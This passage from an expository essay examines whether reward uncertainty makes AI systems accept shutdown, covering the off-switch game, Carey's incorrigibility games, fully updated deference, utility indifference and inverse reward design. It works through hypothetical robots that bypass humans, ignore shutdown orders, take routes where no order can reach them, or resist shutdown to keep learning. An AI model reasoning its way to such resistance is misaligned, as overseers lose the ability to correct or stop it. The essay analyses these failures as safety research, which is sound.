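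Shah and his colleagues got further by assuming that people plan in the same way across similar tasks, along with one of two other assumptions. In one version, the robot knew the true reward function for some of the tasks, learned from those how people plan, and used this to infer the rewards in the rest. The other version assumed that people are close to optimal, so the network first learned to plan optimally and then adjusted to fit their biased behaviour. Shah said this starting point seemed to work reasonably well. He has since come to think that Boltzmann rationality is a sensible default, because it gives every action some probability and better actions more. That is close to the condition Skalse and Abate derived, but Shah still expects Boltzmann rationality to lead to wrong rewards when people's mistakes are systematic.

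The designer has to know the true reward function for some tasks, which resembles the original specification problem, but can choose tasks where it is easy to specify. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, since two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning and so should be worth twice as much as one. This assumes that people treat probabilities rationally, and a bias could make that false. The designer also has to hope that people who misjudge lotteries or small puzzles make the same kinds of mistakes when more is at stake, which an experiment with simulated people on grids can't test.

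## Whether a robot with a wrong prior still accepts shutdown

A designer who can't be sure of the prior or the human model might rely on an off switch instead, because a robot's mistakes matter less if people can stop it. Advocates of CIRL claim that reward uncertainty helps, because a robot that doesn't know what people want has a reason to leave decisions to them, including whether to switch it off. If the robot still had that reason under a wrong prior, the relocation argument would be much weaker, since designers wouldn't need to get the prior right.

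### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model the decision as a short CIRL game. A robot is considering an action with utility u for a human. The human knows u, and the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can do one of three things:

1. act at once and bypass the human, which yields u;
2. switch itself off, which yields 0;
3. defer, by proposing the action and waiting. The human then either allows it, which yields u, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

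A rational human allows the action whenever u is at least 0, so deferring yields max(u, 0). If the robot doesn't consult the human, it can only compare acting with switching itself off on its present belief, and the better of these is worth max(E[u], 0). The incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0).

max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0, so its average is never less than E[u] or 0, and Δ is never negative. If the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative, Δ is above zero and deferring is the best option. This argument depends on the human's choice carrying information about u. If something random, such as lightning, triggered the switch instead, waiting would never be better than both alternatives.

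Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −50. A robot that gives −50 a probability of 0.1 values acting at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 and deferring to the human at 9. A robot that gives −50 a probability of 0.001 values acting at 9.94 and deferring at 9.99. Both robots defer, even though the second underestimates the danger a hundredfold if the true probability is 0.1. But the second robot's incentive to defer is only 0.05, compared with 5 for the first, so a small disadvantage of deferring could outweigh it.

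### A human who sometimes makes mistakes

One such disadvantage is human error. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice 2 per cent of the time, whether the action is good or bad:

| Robot's probability of −50 | Value of acting | Value of deferring, rational human | Value of deferring, 2% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | **9** | **8.72** |
| 0.001 | 9.94 | **9.99** | 9.79 |

The first robot still defers, but the second now acts without waiting for the same human. By Bayes' rule, an objection from this human multiplies the odds of harm by 0.98/0.02, or 49. For the first robot, the odds rise from 1:9 to 49:9, so harm becomes about 84 per cent likely. For the second, they rise from 1:999 to 49:999, which makes harm less than 5 per cent likely, and the robot would still expect the action to be worth about 7.2 after the objection.

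More generally, let p be the robot's probability that the action is harmful, L the loss if it is, G the gain if it isn't, and ε the human's error rate. A robot that would otherwise act defers when

[p / (1 − p)] · (L / G) > ε / (1 − ε).

With L = 50, G = 10 and ε = 0.02, the robot defers if its prior puts the probability of harm, p, above about 0.4 per cent. If the true probability is 10 per cent, the designer can underestimate it by a factor of nearly 25 and the robot will still defer.

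The second robot's decision to bypass the human is sensible if its prior is right, because the human's false alarms would lose about 0.20 on average, while the harm the human prevented would be worth about 0.05. But if the true probability of −50 is 0.1, the robot gives up 4.72 on average each time it bypasses the human.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs et al., 2017) shows that five numbers determine the robot's choice, whatever the robot believes and however the human errs: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the probability that the human chooses correctly in each case. The second robot bypasses the human only because this human sometimes stops good actions. If the human let 2 per cent of harmful actions through but never stopped a good one, the robot would value deferring at 9.989 and would defer again.

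*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the robot's beliefs to two probabilities, one that the human prefers the action and one that the human is rational. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the inequality above implies that the robot should defer only if it thinks the human is more likely to be right than it is itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own analysis assumes that the robot's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and that the human errs mostly when little is at stake. The incentive to defer is then

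Δ = σ² · E[π′(u)] − |μ| · P(C),

where π′(u) is the rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action rises with u, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. A confident robot has a small σ², so the first term shrinks and the robot stops deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't regard this as always a fault. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch.

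A designer might therefore try to make the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In simulations, this strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior, so the designer still needs a good prior.

Neth (2025) supports the relocation argument in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. In his example, Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice and believes its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking has an expected value of 40 and deferring 40.5, so Rob will book without asking if more than about 1.2 per cent of answers are misleading. Answers might be misleading because the line is noisy, or because Alice is lying or deceiving herself. If the robot defers only under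 some priors, designers have to specify a suitable one, which Neth presumes is as hard as specifying the right reward function. The calculation with p and ε suggests that he overstates the difficulty when the designer has thought of the danger, because many inaccurate priors still lead to deference.

Neth also distinguishes deferring, which commits Rob to Alice's answer, from learning her answer, which leaves Rob free to ignore it. At an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob values deferring at slightly less than 40 and learning at 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever Alice said. Free information never lowers expected utility for a standard Bayesian agent, but this guarantees only that Rob is willing to learn Alice's answer.

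Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic about cases where a robot might cause a catastrophe. He argues that a request to shut down is credible evidence of danger, especially if people can express how worried they are. The odds calculation supports him up to a point. If people nearly always make an emphatic request when there is danger, and make one by mistake only once in 10,000 times, the request raises the second robot's odds of harm from 1:999 to about 10:1. A robot that starts at one in a billion would still think harm very unlikely, and would stop only if the possible loss were more than about 100,000 times the gain, as it might be in an existential catastrophe. But no request can persuade a robot that gives the danger zero probability. Thorstad grants that his opponents could defend the assumption that an AI will stay badly confused about human preferences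 even when people state them emphatically, and a wrong prior could cause such confusion.

### A mistake the robot cannot consider

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examines a robot with a wrong prior in a series of small games. The designer writes the reward function correctly nine times in ten and makes a sign error otherwise, but the robot never considers that its reward function might be wrong. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ (2 or −50), and a safe one is worth 1. With the sign error, the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ (2 or 54). The human recommends actions, and the robot treats the recommendations as evidence about θ. In each game, Carey asks whether any instructions could give the human a positive reward on average.

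1. There is no off switch. The faulty robot always takes the risky action, because both 2 and 54 are better than 1. In the 5 per cent of games where the robot is faulty and θ = 1, the human loses 50. Even with the best instructions, the average is −1.05.
2. The human can order a shutdown after the robot has started on the risky path. The faulty robot ignores the order, since it expects at least 2 from continuing and 0 from shutting down.
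3. The designer hard-codes the robot to obey the order. The human recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky path anyway. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9.
4. The hard-coded robot can take a route on which no shutdown order can reach it. The faulty robot takes this route, because it expects the human to order a shutdown by mistake now and then. The average is negative again.
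5. The designer adds a large reward for shutting down. The faulty robot accepts shutdown, but a working robot also shuts itself down, so the average is 0.
6. The designer makes the reward for shutting down equal to what the robot expects from continuing, an approach called utility indifference. If the route around the switch costs a little, the robot doesn't take it, and the instructions from the third game work.
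7. The reward is the same, but the robot gains a little by avoiding the switch, perhaps because it can use the switch's parts for something else. It avoids the switch, and no instructions produce a positive average.

If the robot is exactly indifferent in every case, its choice is undefined. If it broke ties in the human's favour, it would defer whenever the switch was available and lose the autonomy that makes it useful.

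The sign error excludes the true reward function from the robot's hypothesis space whenever θ = 1, so the human's orders can't restore it. With the numbers in the second game, the robot would obey the order if it gave a probability of just over 1 per cent to its sign being wrong and expected the human to make the wrong decision about shutdown 1 per cent of the time.

But the designer would have to think of including that doubt, and of doing the same for every other mistake that could matter. Carey argues that this takes extreme foresight, and that the theorems about deference, which assume a correct posterior, don't cover robots with such errors. He also finds a gap in Milli and colleagues' test, in which a robot obeys for a while and checks how well its model fits the orders. A robot that treats two different actions as the same would predict the orders perfectly, pass the test, and then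 keep performing the worse action. If the better action were shutting down, the robot would permanently ignore orders to shut down.

Carey's alternative is a small module that watches for shutdown commands and can override the rest of the system. It should be simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously. The robot should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it, even if the prior and the reward function are wrong. He thinks it is feasible to describe such systems within CIRL, but the fourth to seventh games show how easily a robot can acquire a reason to avoid the switch. The proposal is based on part of the relocation argument, that designers can't be sure of the whole prior, so they should make shutdown depend on code they can check.

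### Several rounds and costly questions

The off-switch game lasts one round, and the robot loses nothing by consulting the human. Neither assumption suits a household robot, and changing them can make a robot disobey even when its prior is right.

Suppose the game has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 per round and the other +1. The robot proposes the first, and the human tells it to switch off. In a one-round game it would obey. With 99 rounds left, it does better to skip this round and propose the other action. If it thinks that action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, the expected value of staying on is 49.5. The robot disobeys partly because the human can't reject one action without ordering a shutdown. If the human can also reply "wait", a rational human orders a shutdown only when nothing the robot could do would help, so the robot has no reason to stay on after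 that order.

Longer tasks also make the human less reliable, because a plan with many steps is harder to judge than a single action. If the error rate rises from 2 to 10 per cent in the earlier example, the minimum probability of harm needed for the robot to defer rises from about 0.4 to about 2.2 per cent. The robot could ask about one small step at a time, but then it would ask many more questions. As in the attic, a small loss of reward per question can stop a confident robot from asking. If each question reduces the reward by 0.1, the robot that gives −50 a probability of 0.001 wouldn't consult even a perfectly rational human.

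Owners would want some of this behaviour. A robot that asked for permission before picking up each mug or rinsing each plate would be safe but nearly useless. The failures can also be mild. The robot that skipped a round didn't carry out the action the human rejected, and a robot that rinses a plate without asking may still stop when told to. This supports treating corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction, as a matter of degree, and studying robots that are close to corrigible. However, this approach works only if the robot's uncertainty is roughly accurate. The overconfident robot in the earlier example takes the action the human would have stopped.

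### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

A robot may have good reason not to defer even if its prior is correct, the human is rational and questions are free. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with a robot that helps someone delete files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The robot knows whether its code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

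| Person's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits for permission, the person can't tell which code it has. Their best strategy is then to allow it on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the robot instead runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75, and no other pair of strategies does as well.

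If the human knows everything the robot knows, an optimal robot can always defer. But telling the human more doesn't always increase deference. Garber and colleagues construct a variant with three possible versions. When the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the robot always waits. When the person sees the full number, the robot runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. If the robot can communicate without limit, it can report everything it has observed and then defer, but limited communication can make it defer less.

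These refusals benefit the person on average, unlike those of Carey's faulty robot. But a person may be unable to tell whether a robot that has just bypassed them knew something useful or had a bad prior.

### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's decision is the only source of information about u in their game. With other sources, a robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. This possibility is the basis of the fully updated deference objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the objection as the reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute to the research agenda of Russell's group at Berkeley.

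In the usual example, a robot is uncertain among three utility functions, and no single outcome satisfies all three well. Suppose each function has a probability of 1/3, and the robot can achieve 12 on any one by optimising it but then gets 0 on the other two. If the robot shut down, the people would achieve 6 on the true function, because they know what they want but are less capable. Acting on a guess has an expected utility of 4 and shutting down has 6, so the robot seems to have a reason to defer.

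But the robot could stay on, watch people until it knows which function is true, and optimise that one. Even if the delay reduced the result from 12 to 11, this would be much better than 6. A robot that foresees this resists shutdown now, before it has learned anything. The designer could try to stop the robot from learning by making human behaviour uninformative about the true function, but then the robot would have no reason to trust the human's decision either.

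The example assumes that people's true reward function is a fourth one, to which the robot gives zero probability. After learning all it can, the robot settles on one of the three wrong functions and opposes anyone who tries to stop it. The main reply is that this is a fault in the prior. If the prior gave the fourth function some probability, and the robot's observations identified it, the robot would be right to think that people did better with the robot switched on, getting 11 instead of 6. On this view, the example shows nothing about uncertainty beyond the problem of a prior that leaves out the true reward.

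The reply is correct about the example, but it doesn't give the objectors what they wanted. A response to *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* points out that the problem is about corrigibility, which means the AI should shut down when people ask. People want to be able to shut it down in case it has learned the wrong values. The post itself notes that programmers write the rule a robot uses to turn observations into a utility function, and that the problem would apply equally to that rule, because the robot would oppose changes to it just as a robot with a fixed goal opposes changes to its goal. A shutdown guarantee that holds only when the rule is right therefore doesn't protect people when a wrong rule has led the robot to learn the wrong values.

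Shah raised his doubts about the prior and the likelihoods in a comment on michaelcohen's post, where he also wrote that he didn't find fully updated deference very compelling. His view is compatible with the objection once it is restated this way. Most of the danger comes from a wrong prior or human model. When both are right, the robot may still refuse to shut down, but people can expect to gain from its refusals. They still have to trust a robot they can no longer stop, without being able to check that its prior was right.

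### Shutdown without reward uncertainty

Much of the recent work tries to make shutdown independent of the prior. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to optimise a human's utility function, and that getting an AI to do this is itself an open problem. It offers a way to modify any goal so that the AI accepts updates to that goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of utilities guarantees corrigibility in an adapted one-round version of Garber and colleagues' game. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), this approach is lexicographic (the AI satisfies its most important utility first and considers the others only afterwards) and doesn't require the AI to be uncertain about preferences.

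The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes another approach, building an AI with no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) contrasts this with the off-switch game, in which the robot defers less if the human is irrational or the robot is overconfident. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained such agents to collect coins on a grid. The agents learned to be nearly neutral about how long they ran while collecting almost as many coins as possible in the time they had. But Thorstad objects that these agents pass up time they could have used well. If a button would extend the task from two steps to five, they press it only about half the time, however many extra coins they could collect.

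By contrast, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game and adds a shutdown instruction to each act. It requires the human's preferences about shutdown and their preferences about what the robot does to be independent of each other. In all these designs the robot still needs a goal while it runs, and if it must learn that goal from people by Bayes' rule, a designer still has to choose a prior.

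## Where a prior over rewards could come from

The third premise of the relocation argument is that choosing a good prior takes the same knowledge of human values as writing a good reward function. Whether this is true depends on where the designer gets the prior. It could come from a convention such as equal weights, a general preference for simple hypotheses, a reward function someone has already written, or data about other people.

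### Uniform weights on chosen features

The simplest method is to list some features and treat all combinations of weights on them as equally likely, as in the office robot's uniform prior over θ. The designer must also choose a quantity to spread the probability over, because "equally likely" has no meaning without one. So even once the list of features is settled, the method may require an opinion about what people want, though it seems not to.

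Suppose three designers agree that a paperclip is worth somewhere between a quarter of a staple and four staples, which corresponds to values of θ from 0.2 to 0.8. None of them wants to take sides, so each uses a uniform prior. One spreads it over θ, another over the number of staples that a paperclip is worth, and the third over the number of paperclips that a staple is worth. If the human gives no evidence, their robots behave as follows:

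| Quantity with a uniform prior | Probability that the person prefers paperclips | Mean θ | Robot makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ, from 0.2 to 0.8 | 50% | 0.50 | 50 of each |
| Staples per paperclip, from 1/4 to 4 | 80% | 0.63 | 90 paperclips |
| Paperclips per staple, from 1/4 to 4 | 20% | 0.37 | 90 staples |

Most of the interval from 1/4 to 4 lies above 1, so a uniform prior on an exchange rate over that interval favours whichever item the designer chose to value in units of the other.

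The unit of reward matters too. Suppose the first designer keeps the uniform prior over θ but measures every reward in staples, dividing it by 1 − θ. No individual's ranking of the batches changes, so a rational person behaves as before. But the rewards of people who care little about staples are now larger, so they count for more in the average. The robot expects a reward of about 118 from ninety paperclips and 116 from fifty of each, so it makes ninety paperclips. It can't learn which unit is right by watching a rational person choose.

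The choice of features creates a similar problem. If a designer measures noise with two sensors and mess with one, and gives each sensor's weight a uniform prior from 0 to 1, the robot starts out treating noise as twice as important as mess.

These differences often disappear once the person acts. If people follow the threshold policy used earlier, all four robots make the same batch after seeing what the person makes. The designer therefore needs a sensible scale mainly where the robot will get little evidence, and choosing a scale takes far less knowledge than choosing the weights. The list of features is still the harder requirement, because no scale can make up for a missing feature.

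### A universal prior over programs

Russell wants a machine to start with some probability, even if very small, on every logically possible human preference. No list of features achieves that. A universal prior comes closer by assigning some probability to every reward function that a computer program could calculate. The usual version favours short programs, as described earlier, so if the true reward function needs a program 100 bits longer than a rival's, the odds against it start at 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, but 64 observations that each favour it 3 to 1 would overcome those odds.

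The designer still has to supply a human model and decide what the programs take as input. A program that scores camera images describes a different kind of preference from one that scores physical states, and a robot that maximised the first kind might produce images that score well without bringing about the physical states people want. No algorithm can calculate the prior exactly, because none can always find the shortest program that produces a given result.

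The choice of programming language is a further problem, because a function that takes a few bits in one language may take thousands in another. For prediction, this does limited harm. Any general-purpose language can run programs from any other through a translator, so changing the language lengthens the shortest programs by at most the length of the translator. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the number of mistakes in predicting a computable sequence of bits therefore changes only by a constant.

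Their own results concern an agent that acts. AIXI is a theoretical agent that has a universal prior over environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice of language can ruin it. If the agent has a finite lifetime, one language makes all its actions look equally good. Another produces what they call a dogmatic prior, which makes the agent follow almost any routine the designer likes. They construct it in these steps:

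1. Take any computable routine, such as always pulling the same lever, and any ordinary universal prior. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.
2. Add a "hell" hypothesis. It makes the same predictions as the ordinary prior while the agent follows the routine, but says that any departure leads to a reward of 0 for ever.
3. Give this hypothesis 1/ε times as much weight as the ordinary prior, where ε is a small number. With ε = 0.1, its share is about 91 per cent.
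4. While the agent follows the routine, both make the same predictions, so nothing it sees changes their shares.
5. Departing from the routine is then worth at most 0.09, because it could bring a reward only if the hell hypothesis were false. An agent that expects more than 0.1 from the routine therefore never departs from it.

In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such an agent could keep following a routine that gets a third of the bits right, even though random guessing would get half right.

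The mixture still gives every computable environment some probability, so including the true one wasn't enough to protect the agent. Requiring short translators between the chosen language and some standard one wouldn't exclude every such language. With ε = 0.1, the bad language needs at most four extra bits to run the good one's programs. The translator in the other direction has to contain the routine, so it is short when the routine is simple. Leike and Hutter also object that this requirement only moves the choice to the standard language, which is a smaller version of the relocation argument. They describe an attempt to define a natural language by how easily languages simulate one another, which failed because the distribution it required doesn't exist.

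These results are about an agent that sees its rewards but is uncertain about its environment. A CIRL robot sees a person and is uncertain about the reward. Leike and Hutter say their results hold for Bayesian reinforcement learners generally, if the designer can reweight the prior freely. The main exception is an agent that looks further and further ahead in a class of environments where it can always recover from its mistakes. A CIRL robot can face the same trap. Suppose it always serves tea and gives a high probability to the hypothesis that coffee would make the owner seriously ill. As long as nobody mentions coffee, the owner behaves the same way whether or not this is true.

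But the owner can ask for coffee, whereas AIXI learns nothing about other routines unless it tries them. A dogmatic prior over rewards traps a CIRL robot only if people would behave the same way under the true reward and the frightening one. This is much harder to arrange when the human model is fixed and lets people object. It becomes easy again if the universal prior also covers human models, because some hypothesis will explain away any request for coffee. Leike and Hutter also regard their bad languages as unnatural. They prove that universality alone doesn't make a prior safe, but leave open how an ordinary programming language would do.

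A designer could add deliberate exploration. BayesExp, an agent Leike and Hutter discuss, eventually does well on average whatever the language, but it has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous, which would be unacceptable in a home.

### A written reward as evidence

Designers can usually write a reward function that works in the situations they have in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat this function as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function contains no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight through it.

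The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. Let w be a candidate for the true weights, w̃ the weights Alice wrote and M̃ the environment she had in mind. Then

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp( β · E[ w·φ(ξ) | ξ ~ π(ξ | w̃, M̃) ] ).

Here ξ is a path, φ(ξ) gives the total of each feature along it, and π(ξ | w̃, M̃) is the probability that a robot with Alice's weights would take that path in training. The expectation is therefore how good the resulting behaviour would be if w were true, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. This is the Boltzmann model again, applied to the act of writing a reward function. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior:

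P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z̃(w),

where φ̃ is the average of φ(ξ) over those paths, and Z̃(w) adds up the exponential term over every reward function Alice might have written.

There is no lava in training, so the lava total is zero on every path and the lava weight affects neither the exponential nor Z̃(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior on the lava weight is the same as the prior. The robot has learned how Alice trades grass against distance, but it is still as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

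That knowledge alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, the direct route takes five steps and crosses one lava cell, and the detour takes nine steps. If the extra reward for lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, its mean is 0. A robot that maximises expected reward values the direct route at −5 and the detour at −9, so it drives through the lava as the literal robot did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst reward function in a sample from the posterior. The direct route is then worth −15, so the robot takes the detour.

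The caution comes from planning for the worst case, which isn't part of a standard CIRL game. A CIRL robot would take the detour only if it could ask Alice, or if the prior already gave lava a mean below −4. A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a giant pot of gold. This kind of planning also needs a reference point. Without one, if the designer happens to describe one of two actions by zeros, that action is worth 0 under every weight, and the robot picks it unless the other action is better under all of them.

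Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on grid maps with no lava in training and 5 per cent lava in the test. In the easiest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. In another, two sensors agreed about the terrain during training, but in the test, one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. In both versions, the robot using inverse reward design entered lava less often than the robot that took its reward literally. In the version with two sensors, it headed for the target that both sensors agreed on.

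In a harder version, the robot had no lava indicator and instead received 50 raw measurements of each cell. The designer intended rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and fitted a reward function to 1,000 examples of these terrains. The robot still avoided lava, because reward functions that implicitly penalised lava's unusual measurements explained the designer's choice equally well. All the methods did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as target, dirt or grass, because the classifier could label a lava cell as a target.

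Inverse reward design still requires a prior that includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the method would probably fail if terrain were described by its colour values, because no weighted sum of red, green and blue is likely to capture what Alice wants. The method also requires a model of how designers err. Their model assumes that mistakes are independent, but a designer might make the same mistake in every reward function.

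What it does reduce is the amount that the designer has to get right. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell reports experiments in which people designed rewards for several environments. Some of the time they wrote one reward function that had to work in all of the environments together. Otherwise they wrote a separate one for each, and the robot combined them by multiplying their likelihoods:

P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) · Πₙ P(w̃ₙ | w, M̃ₙ).

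In one experiment, 30 people adjusted sliders so that a robot would follow a given path across each of five grid maps. They took less time when they designed a separate reward for each map than when they designed a single reward for all five (p = 0.04), and the robot had lower regret on 100 new maps (p < 0.01). They also rated designing separate rewards as easier, at 5.49 on average against 2.35. Applying inverse reward design to the single reward lowered its regret, but separate rewards still did better (p < 0.001). Another 60 people got similar results with a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person.

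This bears directly on the middle reading of the relocation argument, because it compares two kinds of specification on the same task. People found it easier to supply good evidence for a robot with a prior than to write one reward that worked everywhere. However, the comparison favours the method, because the experimenters had already chosen the relevant features and showed participants the behaviour to aim for. Participants didn't have to work out what they wanted or remember to include lava among the features.

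### Learning the prior from other people

A robot that has helped many people can use what it learned from them to form a prior for the next one. In a hierarchical model, each person's θ comes from a population with unknown characteristics η, such as the proportion who prefer staples. The robot updates its beliefs about η as it meets people, and its prior for a new person is

P(θ_new | data) = Σ_η P(θ_new | η) · P(η | data).

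*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites some of the Bayesian IRL methods developed for several tasks or several reward functions at once. Meta-learning, which has a similar aim, trains a system on many tasks so that it can infer the reward in a new one from only a few observations.

In the attic example, the robot threw the letters away without asking because its prior probability that the owner wanted them was far too low. Suppose the designer had first asked 20 owners, and 18 wanted their letters. With a uniform prior over the proportion, the probability that the next owner wants theirs is (18 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 86 per cent, so the robot no longer throws the letters away. The designer had to know that the question was worth asking, but didn't have to know how people feel about old letters.

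This is the clearest exception to the third premise. The same survey would help someone writing a reward by hand, but that person would have to choose one answer for everybody. The learned prior also allows for the minority who want the letters gone. Even if all 20 owners had wanted to keep theirs, the formula would give the opposite preference a probability of 1/22, whereas the raw frequencies would give it a probability of zero, which no later evidence could raise.

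But learning from more people doesn't correct a wrong model of human behavior. Suppose 600 of 1,000 office workers make two staples, 300 make one of each and 100 make two paperclips. If they follow the threshold policy and θ is spread evenly within each third of its range, the mean θ is 1/3. A robot with the right model would make ninety staples for a new worker it knew nothing about, worth 60 on average. A robot with the reversed model would calculate a mean of 2/3 and make ninety paperclips, worth 30 on average. Observing another million workers would only make it more certain of the wrong mean. Biases that nearly everyone shares are especially dangerous, because comparing people doesn't reveal them.

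Designers can partly learn the human model from data too. Laidlaw and colleagues, whose house-building game draws its goals from a dataset, compared several models of how people build. Models that assume people maximise reward predicted human actions poorly and finished houses faster than people did. A model trained to imitate people predicted their actions better when it used their earlier actions as well as the current state, possibly because the earlier actions show what sort of builder the person is. They also combined the two approaches in a planner that looks for rewarding actions but stays close to the imitation model's predictions.

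Such a model can learn how people pursue a given goal only from recordings in which the goal is known. An experimenter can easily make these recordings for house building by telling people which house to build. No such recordings exist for what someone wants from a career or a friendship, so the designer still has to make assumptions that Mindermann and Armstrong showed can't be derived from behaviour alone.

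### Language models

People have written down much of what they know about one another's wishes. In a 2019 interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*, Russell said that everything people have written, and every film and television broadcast, contains information about human preferences. A language model trained on a large part of this material could give a robot, without a survey, a starting estimate of how many owners want to keep old letters.

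Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use a language model in this role in *GRACE* (Generating Rewards As Code). The system receives recordings of an expert performing a task. A language model writes candidate reward functions as programs, and an evolutionary search keeps and revises those that fit the recordings best. They tested it on simulated robot bodies, a grid world with written instructions, and tasks on an Android phone. They report that it learned accurate rewards, which produced strong policies compared both with imitation and with reinforcement learning on the true reward.

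The language model acts as an informal prior here. Like the universal prior, it covers programs rather than a fixed list of features, but it favours programs that resemble what people have written, whereas the universal prior favours short ones. This makes the search feasible. However, a reward function the model never generates effectively has zero probability, and this gap is harder to notice than an omission from a written list of features. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) also infers goals as open-ended Python programs, which can describe subgoals, the order of steps and physical constraints, while earlier Bayesian methods typically considered a finite set of goals or simple symbolic ones. The paper keeps an explicit human model, in which people are imperfectly rational both in choosing steps and in carrying out movements.

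Success on such tasks is limited evidence about human values, because the tasks' true rewards are known and short enough to write as code, and a language model may have seen similar code in training. A good final policy also doesn't show that the model's initial probabilities were accurate. To test that, researchers would have to compare those probabilities with how often people actually want the things in question. They would need to do this separately for different groups, because a good average can hide large errors about people who write little or are seldom written about. Text also records what people say they want, which can differ from what they would choose.

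A rough guess from a language model would often be enough, though. If the estimate is too low but not zero, clear observations soon correct it. A robot that acts only once, as in the attic example, just needs an estimate high enough to make it ask.

A language model can also suggest models of human behavior. Its training text may mention that people forget passwords and walk to cafés that have closed, facts that were missing from the robots' models in Steinhardt and Evans's examples. But if a suggested model is wrong, further observation of the person may not reveal the error.

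### Updating first and inspecting the result

If a system starting from some prior can learn human preferences, it isn't obvious why designers should put that prior into a powerful agent before the learning is done. They could first update it on all the available evidence in a system that takes no actions, then examine what the system has learned. The system couldn't act on wrong estimates while learning, and people could reject a bad result.

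Advocates of reward uncertainty can accept all of this and still want the robot to keep whatever uncertainty is left, because designers probably can't update the prior fully. Some of the evidence doesn't exist yet. Russell's example in the Future of Life Institute interview is the durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting. He has never tried one and doesn't know whether he would like it, so no amount of data about his past behaviour would answer the question. Lava was similar, since nothing in training showed what Alice thought of it.

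Inspection works best when the inferred reward function is easy to read. GRACE produces code that is meant for people to inspect and verify, whereas nobody could read through a posterior over 10⁴⁰⁰ house plans. Judging a reward function is also often easier than writing one, which counts against the third premise. Someone who couldn't have listed everything they care about may notice at once that the robot has inferred a wish to reset passwords. Inspection can also catch errors that more behavioural data would only reinforce, because the inspector doesn't depend on the robot's model of the human.

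Inspection can't catch everything. The vacuum cleaner's reward for collecting dirt would look sensible to an inspector who didn't foresee how a capable optimiser would exploit it.

### Priors that improve with research

Based on a discussion with Russell, Christiano attributes to him the view that inferring people's goals may be hard in the limit, but that cognitive science may be able to keep up with progress in AI. Designers would then always have a prior good enough for the AI systems of the time, even if no prior was good enough for every future system. Christiano finds this mostly plausible if alignment methods only have to last for a brief period, or if AI largely automates cognitive science.

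In the podcast interview, Russell says the research is necessary because preferences produce behaviour through the whole of human cognition, which he calls "still largely a mystery". Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo, presumably wanted to win, but a robot that assumed he was perfectly rational would conclude that he wanted to lose. To interpret his moves correctly, the robot needs to know what a human player can calculate, which Russell regards as a question for empirical psychology.

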